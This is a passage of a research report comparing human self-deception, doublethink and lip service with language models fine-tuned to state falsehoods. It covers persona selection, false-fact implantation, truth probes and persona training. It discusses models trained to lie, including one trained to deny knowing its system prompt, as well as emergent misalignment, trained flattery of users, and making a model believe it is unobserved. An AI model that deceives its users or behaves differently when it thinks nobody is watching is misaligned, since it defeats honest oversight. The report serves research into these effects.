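The manoeuvre has to be deliberate, because someone who falsifies old newspapers, as Winston does for a living, must know which facts to change. He also has to lose awareness of it, or he would feel that he was lying. Orwell shows the result when O'Brien, a senior Party member, interrogates Winston. O'Brien holds up a photograph proving that three men's confessions were false, destroys it, and says he doesn't remember it. Winston would mind less if he were sure that O'Brien was lying, but he is appalled that O'Brien may really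 have forgotten the photograph, and forgotten forgetting it.

Sam could protect the same conclusion for years, but a Party member can't settle on one, because the Party may demand the opposite next week. Orwell calls the flexibility this takes "blackwhite", which in a Party member means being willing to say that black is white when the Party requires it, and being able to believe it. Fear of the police could bias someone's reasoning in the ordinary way, and then he might meet Mele's conditions for self-deception too. But on Mele's account he could lose the true belief entirely, while doublethink requires him to keep it available.

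Party members manage this partly through what Orwell calls crimestop, a habit they learn as children of stopping, as if by instinct, just before a dangerous thought. Someone good at crimestop misses analogies, overlooks logical errors and misunderstands simple arguments when they would count against the Party. He is bored or repelled by trains of thought that might lead to heresy. Late in the novel, Winston practises crimestop in his cell by telling himself that the Party says ice is heavier than water and training himself not to understand the arguments against it.

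Crimestop keeps contradictory beliefs apart by preventing the inferences that would connect them. Someone who believes that the ration was thirty grams and has risen to twenty could notice the contradiction by asking which number is larger. He can do the arithmetic, but the question doesn't occur to him or seems too tedious to pursue. The habit has to be selective, because Oceania still needs people who can do arithmetic. Orwell writes that two and two might make five in politics or religion, but had to make four for anyone designing a gun or an aeroplane.

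### Could anyone do it?

Doublethink seems to be an extreme case of the static paradox, the puzzle of how anyone could believe both a claim and its negation. A self-deceiver can be unaware of one of the two beliefs, but Orwell's Party member knows that his beliefs contradict each other and holds both anyway.

It matters whether Syme thinks of both opinions at the same moment. People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them, so he could still believe that the ration fell while sincerely thinking that it rose. When his work requires the old figure, he recalls it, notices the contradiction, does the work, and forgets the figure again. On this reading, he holds both beliefs throughout but never consciously accepts the single statement that the ration both fell and rose. This resembles Davidson's partition of the mind, except that Syme crosses the boundary whenever he needs to. The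 reading fits Orwell's description of forgetting and recalling, and it makes doublethink at least conceivable.

The deliberate forgetting is harder to accept. To decide to forget the photograph, O'Brien has to think about it, and the decision itself gives him something else to forget. Habit might solve part of the problem, since a man trained from childhood to turn away from certain subjects may do so without deciding to. But the more he relies on habit, the less deliberate the forgetting is. People might well be capable of habitual forgetting. It is much more doubtful that they can produce their own ignorance on purpose and with precision, as Orwell describes, and a novel isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

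The Party member may instead accept the official claim without believing it. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used "accept" to mean adopting a claim as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not one feels it to be true. A barrister preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. People can choose what to accept, and can accept different things for different purposes without paradox. But the barrister knows she is keeping her doubts to herself, and if O'Brien were like her, he wouldn't have the feeling of complete truthfulness that Orwell describes.

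### Compartmentalization

Orwell saw contradictory beliefs in free countries too. In his 1946 essay "In Front of Your Nose", he recalled that before the Second World War many people in Britain wanted to stand up to Germany but opposed having enough weapons to do it. No authority required them to hold both views. Someone could do so comfortably by relying on one when discussing Hitler and the other when discussing military spending.

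The philosopher David Lewis gave a simpler example in "Logic for Equivocators" (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street, in Princeton, ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the angle between the street and the railway is at least 90 − 20 − 20 = 50 degrees, which contradicts the third.

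Lewis thought that his beliefs were in fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent, and he never used all three beliefs in the same situation, so he didn't conclude that he had believed an outright contradiction.

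This account predicts, rather oddly, that Lewis's answer to a question about the railway would have depended on the situation. If he was thinking about the street as running east to west, and someone asked which way the railway ran, he might have reasoned that it was parallel and answered "east to west". On a train, he might have said "north to south". He wouldn't have been lying either time. Asking which answer he really believed assumes that one belief about the railway guided him everywhere, and on Lewis's account none did.

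Andy Egan argued in "Seeing and Believing" (2008) that fragmentation could be useful even to someone who, unlike us, had the brainpower to check every belief against every other. Suppose a person's senses sometimes make him believe things before he can check them. If each new belief immediately affected everything else he believed, one illusion could distort many of his other beliefs. If his beliefs are fragmented, he can act on the new information in one setting while his other beliefs remain as they were, and correct the mistake later.

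In "Fragmentation and Information Access" (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe people by the information available to them for each task. Someone asked for an English word that ends in "mt" may be stuck, yet say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". If we say simply that she knows it, or that she doesn't, we will wrongly predict her response to one of these questions. Elga and Rayo would list each task with the information she can use for it. Two entries in such a list could also conflict. A cook might have learned for a quiz that water boils at 90 °C and still use 100 °C when cooking.

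The cook may have no reason to keep the two figures apart. He may correct himself as soon as he faces a question that requires both, such as whether the water in his pan is hotter than the boiling point he gave in the quiz. Lewis did something like this when he put his beliefs together and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest, which neither fragment had contained.

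The correction isn't guaranteed, because the cook might answer from whichever fragment the question brings up first and never notice the other figure. He might also prefer not to compare them. If he staked his reputation on the quiz answer and avoids thinking about it while cooking, a motive is keeping the two figures apart and he is moving towards self-deception. If the quizmaster could have him arrested and he has learned to find the comparison boring, he has something like crimestop.

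### Lip service

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran studied people who misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. He called this preference falsification, and applied the same idea to people who misrepresent what they know. He took an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a sign in his window that reads "Workers of the world, unite!" The greengrocer has probably never thought much about the slogan. He displays it because he might get into trouble if he didn't.

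Kuran distinguishes the greengrocer's private preference from his public one, and explains the public one as a trade-off. The greengrocer keeps his good standing with the authorities by displaying the sign, but gives up the satisfaction of saying what he thinks. As the punishment for honesty grows, more people display the sign without having to change their minds. At home with people he trusts, the greengrocer says something else. None of this is paradoxical, because he has one set of beliefs and knows when he is departing from it.

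Lip service can therefore end suddenly. "Now Out of Never" (1991), Kuran's article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, imagines a society of ten people. Each joins the public opposition once a certain percentage of the population has joined, and their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests, which makes the opposition 10%, but that isn't enough for anyone else to join.

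Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 20 has an unpleasant encounter at a government office, and her threshold falls to 10. She joins, the opposition reaches 20%, and the other person with a threshold of 20 joins too. That makes 30%, which brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Eight of those nine have the same private opinions and thresholds as the day before.

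Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the people who took part. He cites a survey of East Germans after the Berlin Wall fell, in which 76% said the revolution had totally surprised them. Each had known their own opinion but not how many others shared it. Speech after a revolution isn't reliable evidence of earlier beliefs either, because former supporters of the regime then have a reason to claim they always opposed it. The sign in the window is equally poor evidence of belief, and language models trained to repeat state censorship pose a similar problem.

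Kuran also thought that private beliefs could change if the pressure lasted long enough. When nobody criticises a policy in public, people hear fewer arguments against it. The greengrocer may remember his objections, but his grandchildren may never learn them. They could sincerely believe the slogan without anyone having deceived themselves.

### Does saying something change what people believe?

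That change takes place across generations and depends on what people hear. The greengrocer might also come to believe the slogan just from displaying it every day. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) tested whether saying something can make the speaker believe it.

They started from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel pressure to resolve a conflict between things they know about themselves. A man who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite has such a conflict. A good reason for saying it, such as a large payment or a serious threat, reduces the conflict. If D stands for everything that conflicts with his having said it and C for everything that fits with it, the total dissonance depends on

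D ÷ (D + C).

In a made-up example, if D is 4 and a small payment makes C equal to 1, the fraction is 0.8. If a large payment raises C to 12, the fraction falls to 0.25. People can reduce the dissonance by starting to believe what they said. The theory therefore predicts, surprisingly, that people change their minds most when the payment was only just enough to get them to speak.

Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford University spend half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, then another half an hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some students that his usual assistant was away, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable and to be on call to do this again. The next participant was a student working for the experimenters, and she mentioned that a friend had found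 the experiment boring. Most of the students assured her that it was very interesting. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know what anyone had been paid asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

The control group, who hadn't told anyone that the tasks were fun, gave an average rating of −0.45. The students who received $20 gave almost the same rating, −0.05, but those who received $1 gave +1.35. Festinger and Carlsmith considered whether the $1 students had persuaded themselves by trying harder to convince the woman. They recorded and transcribed the conversations and had two independent raters score them. The raters gave the $20 students slightly higher scores for how much they praised the tasks and how convincing they were, so there was no sign that the $1 students had tried harder.

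The result is striking, but each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also excluded 11 of the 71 students they tested, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they had been hired to say otherwise. These two were probably among the least likely to have come to enjoy the tasks, so excluding them may have raised the $1 group's average rating. Nobody rated the tasks before speaking to the woman, so the experiment shows a difference between groups rather than a change in any individual.

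Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid. They asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that they were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. Being told to write it gives people an excuse, much as $20 does, so the theory predicts that they will change their minds less. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this version, using a design based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper that had only ten people in each group.

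The replication involved 39 laboratories in 19 countries and 4,898 students. Most of those who wrote against their own opinion had to argue that their university should raise its tuition fees. A third group wrote about other policies the university might look into. Vaidis and colleagues had the students rate their agreement with the proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree) after writing, and in most laboratories also at least a week before.

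Being reminded of the choice made no detectable difference. Students reminded that they could refuse moved 1.00 point towards supporting the proposal, and students simply told to write moved 0.97. The reminder had worked, since the first group reported feeling considerably freer to decline.

Writing the essay changed opinions, but only slightly. Students who wrote about other policies moved 0.47 points, about half as far. After arguing for the proposal, the students who were free to refuse still gave it an average of 2.60 out of 9, so most of them remained firmly against it.

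Several critics think the choice wasn't clear enough. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the students who had simply been told to write rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt enough dissonance to change their minds as well. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that nine earlier studies had reported even higher ratings in the corresponding group, and that researchers had still taken their results to support the theory. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among students who argued against their own opinion, those who felt freer changed their minds more. But Sleegers and colleagues note that someone who hates the idea of higher fees might both feel pushed into writing the essay and be hard to persuade.

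Sleegers and colleagues weaken the case for dissonance theory's most surprising prediction, though they don't claim to have disproved the theory, and nobody in the replication was offered $1 or $20 to lie. In their list of earlier essay and payment experiments since 1967, most studies had fewer than 25 people in each group, and none had registered its analysis plan in advance.

It is also unclear why the essays had any effect. Students who argued against their own opinion reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as dissonance theory would suggest. But Vaidis and colleagues found that, among the students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the proposal, which is hard to explain if people changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons. This fits with experiments by Irving Janis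 and Bert King in the 1950s, in which people who had to improvise a speech against their own opinion changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared one.

If that is right, the risk comes from having to think of arguments. The greengrocer can put up his sign every morning without changing his beliefs, but a journalist who has to invent new reasons for the same slogan every week is at more risk of coming to believe it. However, the replication measured opinions immediately after one five-minute task, so it doesn't show what years of this would do to her.

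### Comparing the four states

The table describes a typical case of each state. The entry on what guides a self-deceiver's actions follows Mele's account. Philosophers who think the self-deceiver still believes the truth would give that belief a larger role.

| | Source of pressure | Awareness | What guides action | What ends the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | The person's own wish or fear | Unaware of the bias, but may suspect the truth | Mostly the false belief, with some avoidance of evidence | Evidence too strong to explain away, or a change in the motive |
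| Doublethink | An authority | Aware of the manoeuvre while performing it, then forgets it | The official belief in matters of loyalty, and the true one where a task requires it | Losing the habit of crimestop, or a failure that nobody can ignore |
| Compartmentalization | None needed | Unaware of the conflict | Whichever belief the situation brings up | A question that calls on both beliefs |
| Lip service | An authority or social pressure | Fully aware | The private belief, except where others might punish it | The pressure lifts |

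Suppose four cooks, one in each state, all say that water boils at 90 °C but wait for 100 °C before adding pasta. A friend points out the mismatch. The cook with compartmentalized beliefs is surprised and corrects one of the figures. The self-deceiver has an explanation ready, perhaps that his thermometer reads ten degrees too high. The doublethinker doesn't understand the friend's point and changes the subject. The cook who is paying lip service already knew about the mismatch and says so if he trusts the friend. If he suspects that the friend is an informer, he may blame the thermometer or pretend not to understand.

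## What would each human comparison predict about a fine-tuned model?

The four cooks react differently to their friend because they are in different states of mind. A fine-tuned model that says water boils at 90 °C may not be in a state like any of theirs, in which case knowing how liars and self-deceivers behave wouldn't help us predict its behaviour. To take the comparison seriously, we need a reason to think that training on human text gives a network human patterns of behaviour, including ones absent from its fine-tuning examples.

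### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer such a reason with their persona selection model. A persona is the character that a model's outputs express. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may be formal at work and relaxed with friends and still have a single persona, since the person and the situation together predict the writing. Personas therefore help a network that learns by predicting text. If the first page of a letter shows that the writer is vain and badly informed, a network that detects this will better predict the second page.

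Marks and colleagues treat each fine-tuning example as evidence about which of many possible characters the assistant is. Characters who would give the trained answer become more probable, the rest become less probable, and the model's later behaviour depends on which ones remain. This is roughly Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

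How this might work for the boiling point can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that before fine-tuning, the network gives a probability of 4% to a character who knows the boiling point but lies about it, 1% to one who learned 90 °C from a bad textbook, and 95% to characters who would never say 90 °C. If the liar and the textbook reader would both say 90 °C every time, the examples rule out everyone else and leave these two at four to one, so the liar ends up at 80%. But a liar might pick a different wrong figure each time, and say 90 °C only one time in ten. After two examples, the liar's share is then proportional to 0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0004 and the textbook reader's to 0.01, so the textbook reader ends up at 96%.

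We can't use the persona selection model to predict which character a set of false answers will produce unless we know how probable each character was before fine-tuning and how it would talk. Marks and colleagues also think fine-tuning probably does more than reweigh characters.

Part of the evidence for their view is that training can spread in ways that would otherwise be puzzling. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names have no bearing on the number of states, but a person who used them might well have believed there were 38. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned only on third-person stories about people, after which the assistant took on those people's traits. The stories don't show the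 assistant answering anyone, so a learned link between particular questions and answers can't easily explain the change.

Marks and colleagues also argue that personas should be easy to reuse in training. Nearly all the examples used to turn a predictor into an assistant are conversations in which the assistant behaves as some person might. The network can already simulate people, so adjusting that ability is a smaller change than building a new one. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

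### A mapping with no character behind it

An appeal to small changes can also support the opposite conclusion. If fine-tuning favours only the answer "90 °C" to a question about the boiling point, the smallest change might be to link that question to that answer and change nothing else. On this local-mapping hypothesis, asking what sort of character would say 90 °C is pointless because no character is involved. Slocum and colleagues describe one version as a "trigger reflex" that a direct question or a keyword sets off.

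Something like this can happen with model editing, in which researchers alter a fact by changing selected weights directly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes models edited to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", with high confidence. They gave the same answer when the edit itself used the negated sentence. The edit seems to have linked a name to a word, largely regardless of the sentence's meaning. However, editing methods search for the internal state that steers the output most effectively, so they may encourage such shortcuts more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

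Ordinary training can also leave related pieces of knowledge unconnected. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to retrieve A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that even models trained with methods that reduce this problem still stored the two directions as separate entries. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that models can learn parallel representations of one concept when it is presented in different forms, such as English and Swahili text. If a network can store "water boils at 90 °C" separately from whatever it uses to judge whether a pan is boiling, training can change one without changing the other.

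Another common idea, the surface alignment hypothesis, is compatible with both views. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as the claim that fine-tuning mostly changes style and draws out abilities the model already had, and leaves stored facts in place. A model that still stored the true figure of 100 °C after fine-tuning might have acquired a reflex, or it might be simulating a liar who knows that figure.

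It can be hard to tell a local mapping from questions to answers apart from a poorly specified character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model answered yes in its reasoning, began its reply with no, and then corrected itself. They attributed the error to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions, which sounds like a local mapping. But their best guess is that the network was simulating a character based on conflicting evidence, like an actor given inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but if the persona selection model can accommodate this case, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it unless someone commits to predictions in advance.

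The two hypotheses could be right about different training runs. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a default persona influences a model's replies in every context, while particular prompts bring out local personas. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect replies in every context, while training that changes only a local persona should affect only replies to the prompts that bring it out.

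One study fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts (text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message). Models that learned one of the behaviours, mentioning goblins, under "You are a helpful assistant" also did it under other prompts, while models that learned it under certain other prompts mostly did it only under the prompt used in training. The further a model's internal activations under a prompt, measured before training, were from those under the default prompt, the more the behaviour was limited to that prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

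Zhao and colleagues also trained a model under a "playful" prompt to reproduce its default responses to ordinary web text, then trained it under the same prompt to flatter users. The flattery was 5.6 points stronger under the playful prompt than under others, compared with 26.0 points when they skipped the first step. This makes the correlation look less like a coincidence. A sceptic could still reply that any habit carries over more easily between contexts that a network processes similarly, and that what those contexts share need not be called a persona.

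In this middle position, the boiling-point model's answer depends on the training prompt. A model trained to answer 90 °C with no system prompt should give that answer almost everywhere, while one trained to give it as the host of a joke quiz might do so only on the quiz.

The two hypotheses' predictions differ most clearly on subjects that the training examples don't mention. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues created two relevant datasets. For the first, they told a model to answer according to a false claim and never acknowledge that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, so the model was trained only on the resulting conversations. If fine-tuning teaches a purely local mapping, that mapping should be much the same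 for both datasets and leave unrelated subjects unaffected. If fine-tuning selects a character, the way the answers are written could suggest someone hiding the truth in the first dataset and a sincere believer in the second.

### Seven figures and six tests

If the persona selection model is at least partly right, the boiling-point model might resemble a liar, a self-deceiver, a doublethinker or a compartmentalized believer. It might also resemble an actor, who doesn't mean to mislead anyone when speaking for a character who believes that water boils at 90 °C, or the woman with the bad textbook, who has simply changed her mind. Finally, it might resemble a reciter, the closest human equivalent of a local mapping, who has learned "water boils at 90 °C" as one might learn a sentence in a foreign language and can't do anything with it except repeat it.

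Five of the tests are the direct question, the question about a pan at 95 °C, a challenge to the claim, a truth probe, and the model's reasoning text. The sixth is honesty on unrelated topics. Researchers often test this with the questions they use to detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broadly harmful or dishonest behaviour. Sturgeon and colleagues, for example, ask 24 open questions 50 times each and don't count incoherent replies as misaligned. These questions measure more than honesty, because a reply can be cruel without being false. A stricter test would ask about facts the model demonstrably still knows and count how often it misstates them.

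The predictions in the table are this report's inferences from the accounts of each human state. Mele, Orwell, Lewis and Kuran were writing about people, not language models. "Open" means the account allows more than one result.

| Figure | Direct question | Pan at 95 °C | Challenge | Truth probe | Reasoning text | Honesty on unrelated topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 90 °C | Open: "boiling" if he protects his story, "not boiling" if he misses the connection | Defends 90 °C while the lie is useful | Ranks 100 °C higher | Open: may mention 100 °C and a reason to hide it | Lower; under lip service, lower only where there is similar pressure |
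| Self-deceiver | 90 °C | "Boiling" on Mele's account; open if the true belief survives | Defends 90 °C more stubbornly than ordinary facts | Ranks 90 °C slightly higher on Mele's account; open if the true belief survives | Argues towards 90 °C | Unchanged, except where the same motive applies |
| Doublethinker | 90 °C | "Boiling" where loyalty is at stake, "not boiling" where a task needs the true figure | Doesn't follow the objection | Open: may vary with the setting | Stops short of comparing the figures | Lower wherever the authority demands a falsehood |
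| Compartmentalized believer | 90 °C | "Not boiling", if the question brings up what he knows about cooking | Corrects himself if the challenge brings up both figures | Open: may vary with the setting | Uses one figure without mentioning the other | Unchanged |
| Actor | 90 °C in role | "Boiling" in role | Defends 90 °C in role and gives 100 °C out of it | Ranks 100 °C higher | Open: may mention the role or stay in it | Unchanged outside the role |
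| Person who has changed her mind | 90 °C | "Boiling" | Defends 90 °C about as firmly as other facts | Ranks 90 °C higher | Uses 90 °C as an ordinary premise | Unchanged |
| Reciter | 90 °C, if the wording is familiar | "Not boiling", unless the word sets off the phrase | Open: repeats the phrase or drops it, but has no reasons to give | Ranks 100 °C higher, as before training | Gives no reasons for 90 °C, or works with 100 °C | Unchanged |

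Asking the question directly is almost useless for telling the seven comparisons apart, because all of them give the trained answer. It helps a little in identifying the reciter, who may fail when the wording changes, and the actor, who can step out of the role.

The person who has changed her mind is the easiest to predict, because she uses her new belief wherever she used the old one. If a fine-tuned model is like her, tests should find no surviving belief in the true figure, and any further mistakes, such as those about steam or cooking times, should be honest.

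The reciter gives the same direct answer, but with almost none of this supporting it. His views about the pan don't depend on 90 °C, so he relies on what he knew before. The truth probe should still favour 100 °C, unless it responds to how likely the wording is. Thousands of repetitions make "water boils at 90 °C" more likely, so a probe might score it as truer even if the reciter never believed it.

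A liar also keeps the true figure but can reason about it, and he should be the least trustworthy on other subjects. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret, and could train it to say either that it doesn't know what the prompt is or that it can't reveal it. They predict that training on the first reply, which is untrue, will favour a persona more willing to lie. By the same reasoning, a character who knows the boiling point and still says 90 °C probably tells other lies.

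*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* casts doubt on how far this reasoning goes, suggesting that general deception may require agency, private information that persists, and successful concealment over time. A human liar has to remember what he told the cook and keep the cook from checking it with a thermometer. Answering "90 °C" a few thousand times in separate short exchanges requires none of this, so it may not teach a model much about lying.

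The prediction is weaker still for someone paying lip service. If the police made him say 90 °C, his answer is poor evidence that he is dishonest. Marks and colleagues similarly point out that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Fine-tuning data that makes the coercion or the role plain should therefore damage the model's honesty elsewhere less than data that shows only the false answer.

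The self-deceiver's row has the most serious gaps, because philosophers disagree about what he believes. On Mele's account, he believes 90 °C but suspects that he may be wrong, so his results should be much like those of the woman with the textbook, except that the probe should show a smaller margin and he should resist evidence more. On the accounts of Audi, Gendler, and Funkhouser and Fernández, he still believes 100 °C, so the probe could favour the truth even though he sincerely says otherwise. None of the six tests measures what someone believes about his own beliefs, which is where Funkhouser and Fernández locate the mistake. The comparison also requires a motive, and a few thousand bare answers of "90 °C" don't obviously provide one.

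### Whose belief does the truth probe read?

These predictions treat the model as one person, but the persona selection model involves both a network and a character it simulates. Marks and colleagues discuss a character in a story who says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may know this is false and intend the character to be wrong, or may believe it too, and the text of the story could be the same in both cases.

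A network could likewise still represent 100 °C as true while simulating a woman who sincerely believes 90 °C. She would say that the pan was boiling and defend the 90 °C figure, but a probe of what the network represents as true might still favour 100 °C. The table predicts these results for an actor, even though the character has changed her mind. Its predictions for someone who has changed her mind therefore depend on the network having changed along with the character.

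Dung and Thormann (2026) describe a view of role-play on which a model can behave to some degree like an agent with beliefs and desires, and we can use those words to interpret it without claiming that the model itself has them. Marks and colleagues think there might also be a persona between the model and the assistant, which plays the assistant as an actor plays Hamlet. If this persona played the part faithfully, it would make no difference to the model's behaviour while in character, but it might instead distort the part for its own ends, which would make it closer to a liar.

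### Figures that the tests can't separate

An actor and someone paying lip service both know that water boils at 100 °C, say 90 °C because the situation calls for it, and are honest elsewhere. An experimenter could try to tell which one a model resembles by varying the punishment for saying 100 °C, but the result may be ambiguous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model stops saying 90 °C when the experimenter removes the threat, it may have been lying because of the threat, or it may be playing a character who was.

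The compartmentalized believer and the reciter may also give the same results. Both can say 90 °C when asked directly, treat the pan as not yet boiling, and remain honest about everything else. They differ in whether they can reason from the false figure in the setting where they learned it. Suppose the model learned 90 °C in a quiz, and the quizmaster asks whether water at 92 °C is above or below its boiling point. A compartmentalized believer answers "above", because he reasons from 90 °C in the quiz. A reciter has only memorized the phrase, so he answers "below" or guesses.

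A self-deceiver who still holds the true belief is hard to tell from a doublethinker, since both sincerely assert 90 °C and avoid anything that would show it to be false. The experimenter could try to distinguish them by having the authority require 80 °C instead. The doublethinker should then adopt 80 °C and forget that he ever said 90 °C, while the self-deceiver should keep protecting 90 °C because he cares about that figure.

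Averages could mislead even where the table gives clear predictions, because training may leave several characters probable. One reply might come from a liar and the next from a badly taught student. If the model says the pan is boiling in half of its replies, it might resemble a doublethinker, or it might be alternating between a person who has changed her mind and a reciter. Asking several questions within one conversation would help distinguish these cases. If the model is alternating, the conversations in which it calls the pan boiling should also be the ones in which it reasons from 90 °C.

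## Does a model trained to state a falsehood come to believe it?

Researchers sometimes want a model to hold a false belief. For example, a model that believes nobody is testing it may show them how it would behave unobserved. The model has to apply the false claim, not just repeat it, much as the woman with the bad textbook uses 90 °C wherever she used to use 100 °C. Researchers have therefore had good reason to check how widely a trained claim affects what a model says and does. Some of their models apply the claim almost as consistently as she does, but training is least reliable when the claim contradicts something the model knows well.

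### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues tried three methods, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The simplest was a system prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 of these, designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used whichever worked best. The second method, AlphaEdit, edits the model's weights directly. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model generated news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that took the claim for granted, and the researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

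Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, which varied in how much the model had to unlearn. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as the claim that in January 2025 Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others misstated earlier news or were plausible-sounding technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The hardest were claims they call egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law.

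The first measure of belief depth is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well on this measure. The model trained on the gravity claim even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing did badly throughout. It often implanted one consequence of a claim without the rest, roughly as the local-mapping hypothesis predicts.

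Document-trained models held to the false claim under scrutiny more than prompted models did. When the researchers told the models to answer from first principles, the prompted models often went back to the truth, while the document-trained models barely changed. In debates, the document-trained models often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented world. When they were asked to find the errors in a text that stated the false claim, they usually missed the claim unless it was egregious.

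Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken the models' adherence to the false claims either, even when they were told to look for contradictions with other things they knew. Slocum and colleagues asked document-trained versions of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to think for up to 30 steps, or to reason as if they had anything from five seconds to a full working day.

The prompted models' retreat from the claim may not show that they disbelieved it. They were instructed first to treat the claim as true and later to answer from common sense, so they may have been following the later instruction. That explanation is less plausible for the debates, where they also often abandoned the claim even though the opponent offered arguments instead of instructions.

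Slocum and colleagues counted an implantation as successful only if a truth probe scored the false statement as true and the original fact as false. By this standard, both prompting and document training succeeded for most claims, though not the egregious ones. So the prompted models passed a test of internal belief even though many abandoned the claim under pressure.

In a stricter test, researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts it hadn't been trained on. They then looked for any direction in the activations that separated true from false, training a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and testing it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. Among the claims implanted by training on documents, it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

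A model may represent two statements differently without disbelieving either. Slocum and colleagues found that their stricter probe responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have detected the documents' style. Including true facts implanted in the same way reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

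The false beliefs that took hold most deeply were therefore the ones that conflicted least with what the model already knew. A model that accepts the claim about Indonesia isn't contradicting anything it knows, and is much like someone who has read a false news report. The false claims about the boiling point of water and the law of gravity conflict with existing knowledge, and the evidence suggests that this knowledge may remain available even after training on 40,000 documents.

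### Playing Darwin

Synthetic documents describe a world in which the claim is true, while training a model to play a character only introduces someone who would make the claim. Character training therefore tests the comparison with an actor more directly. A model asked to play Charles Darwin may say that an invisible ether carries light through space. Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to know whether the model also starts to treat this as true.

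The experiment used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of a period. Each persona had 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on the same topics that the person would have rejected. If training made a model score all falsehoods higher, scores would rise for both sets, but if the model took on the persona's beliefs, they should rise only for the first.

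Ordinary persona training used 300 questions and in-character answers for each persona. On the surface, it worked very well. The trained Llama models answered in character 98.4% of the time when asked about their name, birthplace, era and occupation. The table compares this training with two other kinds. The first column of figures uses rescaled probe scores, from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
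|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts from a short written description of the character's voice and outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its own out-of-character answers, then trains it on descriptions of itself written in character. The misaligned model was trained on bad medical advice, and its row covers different claims. Its probe score covers statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while its other two figures cover a wider set of topics.

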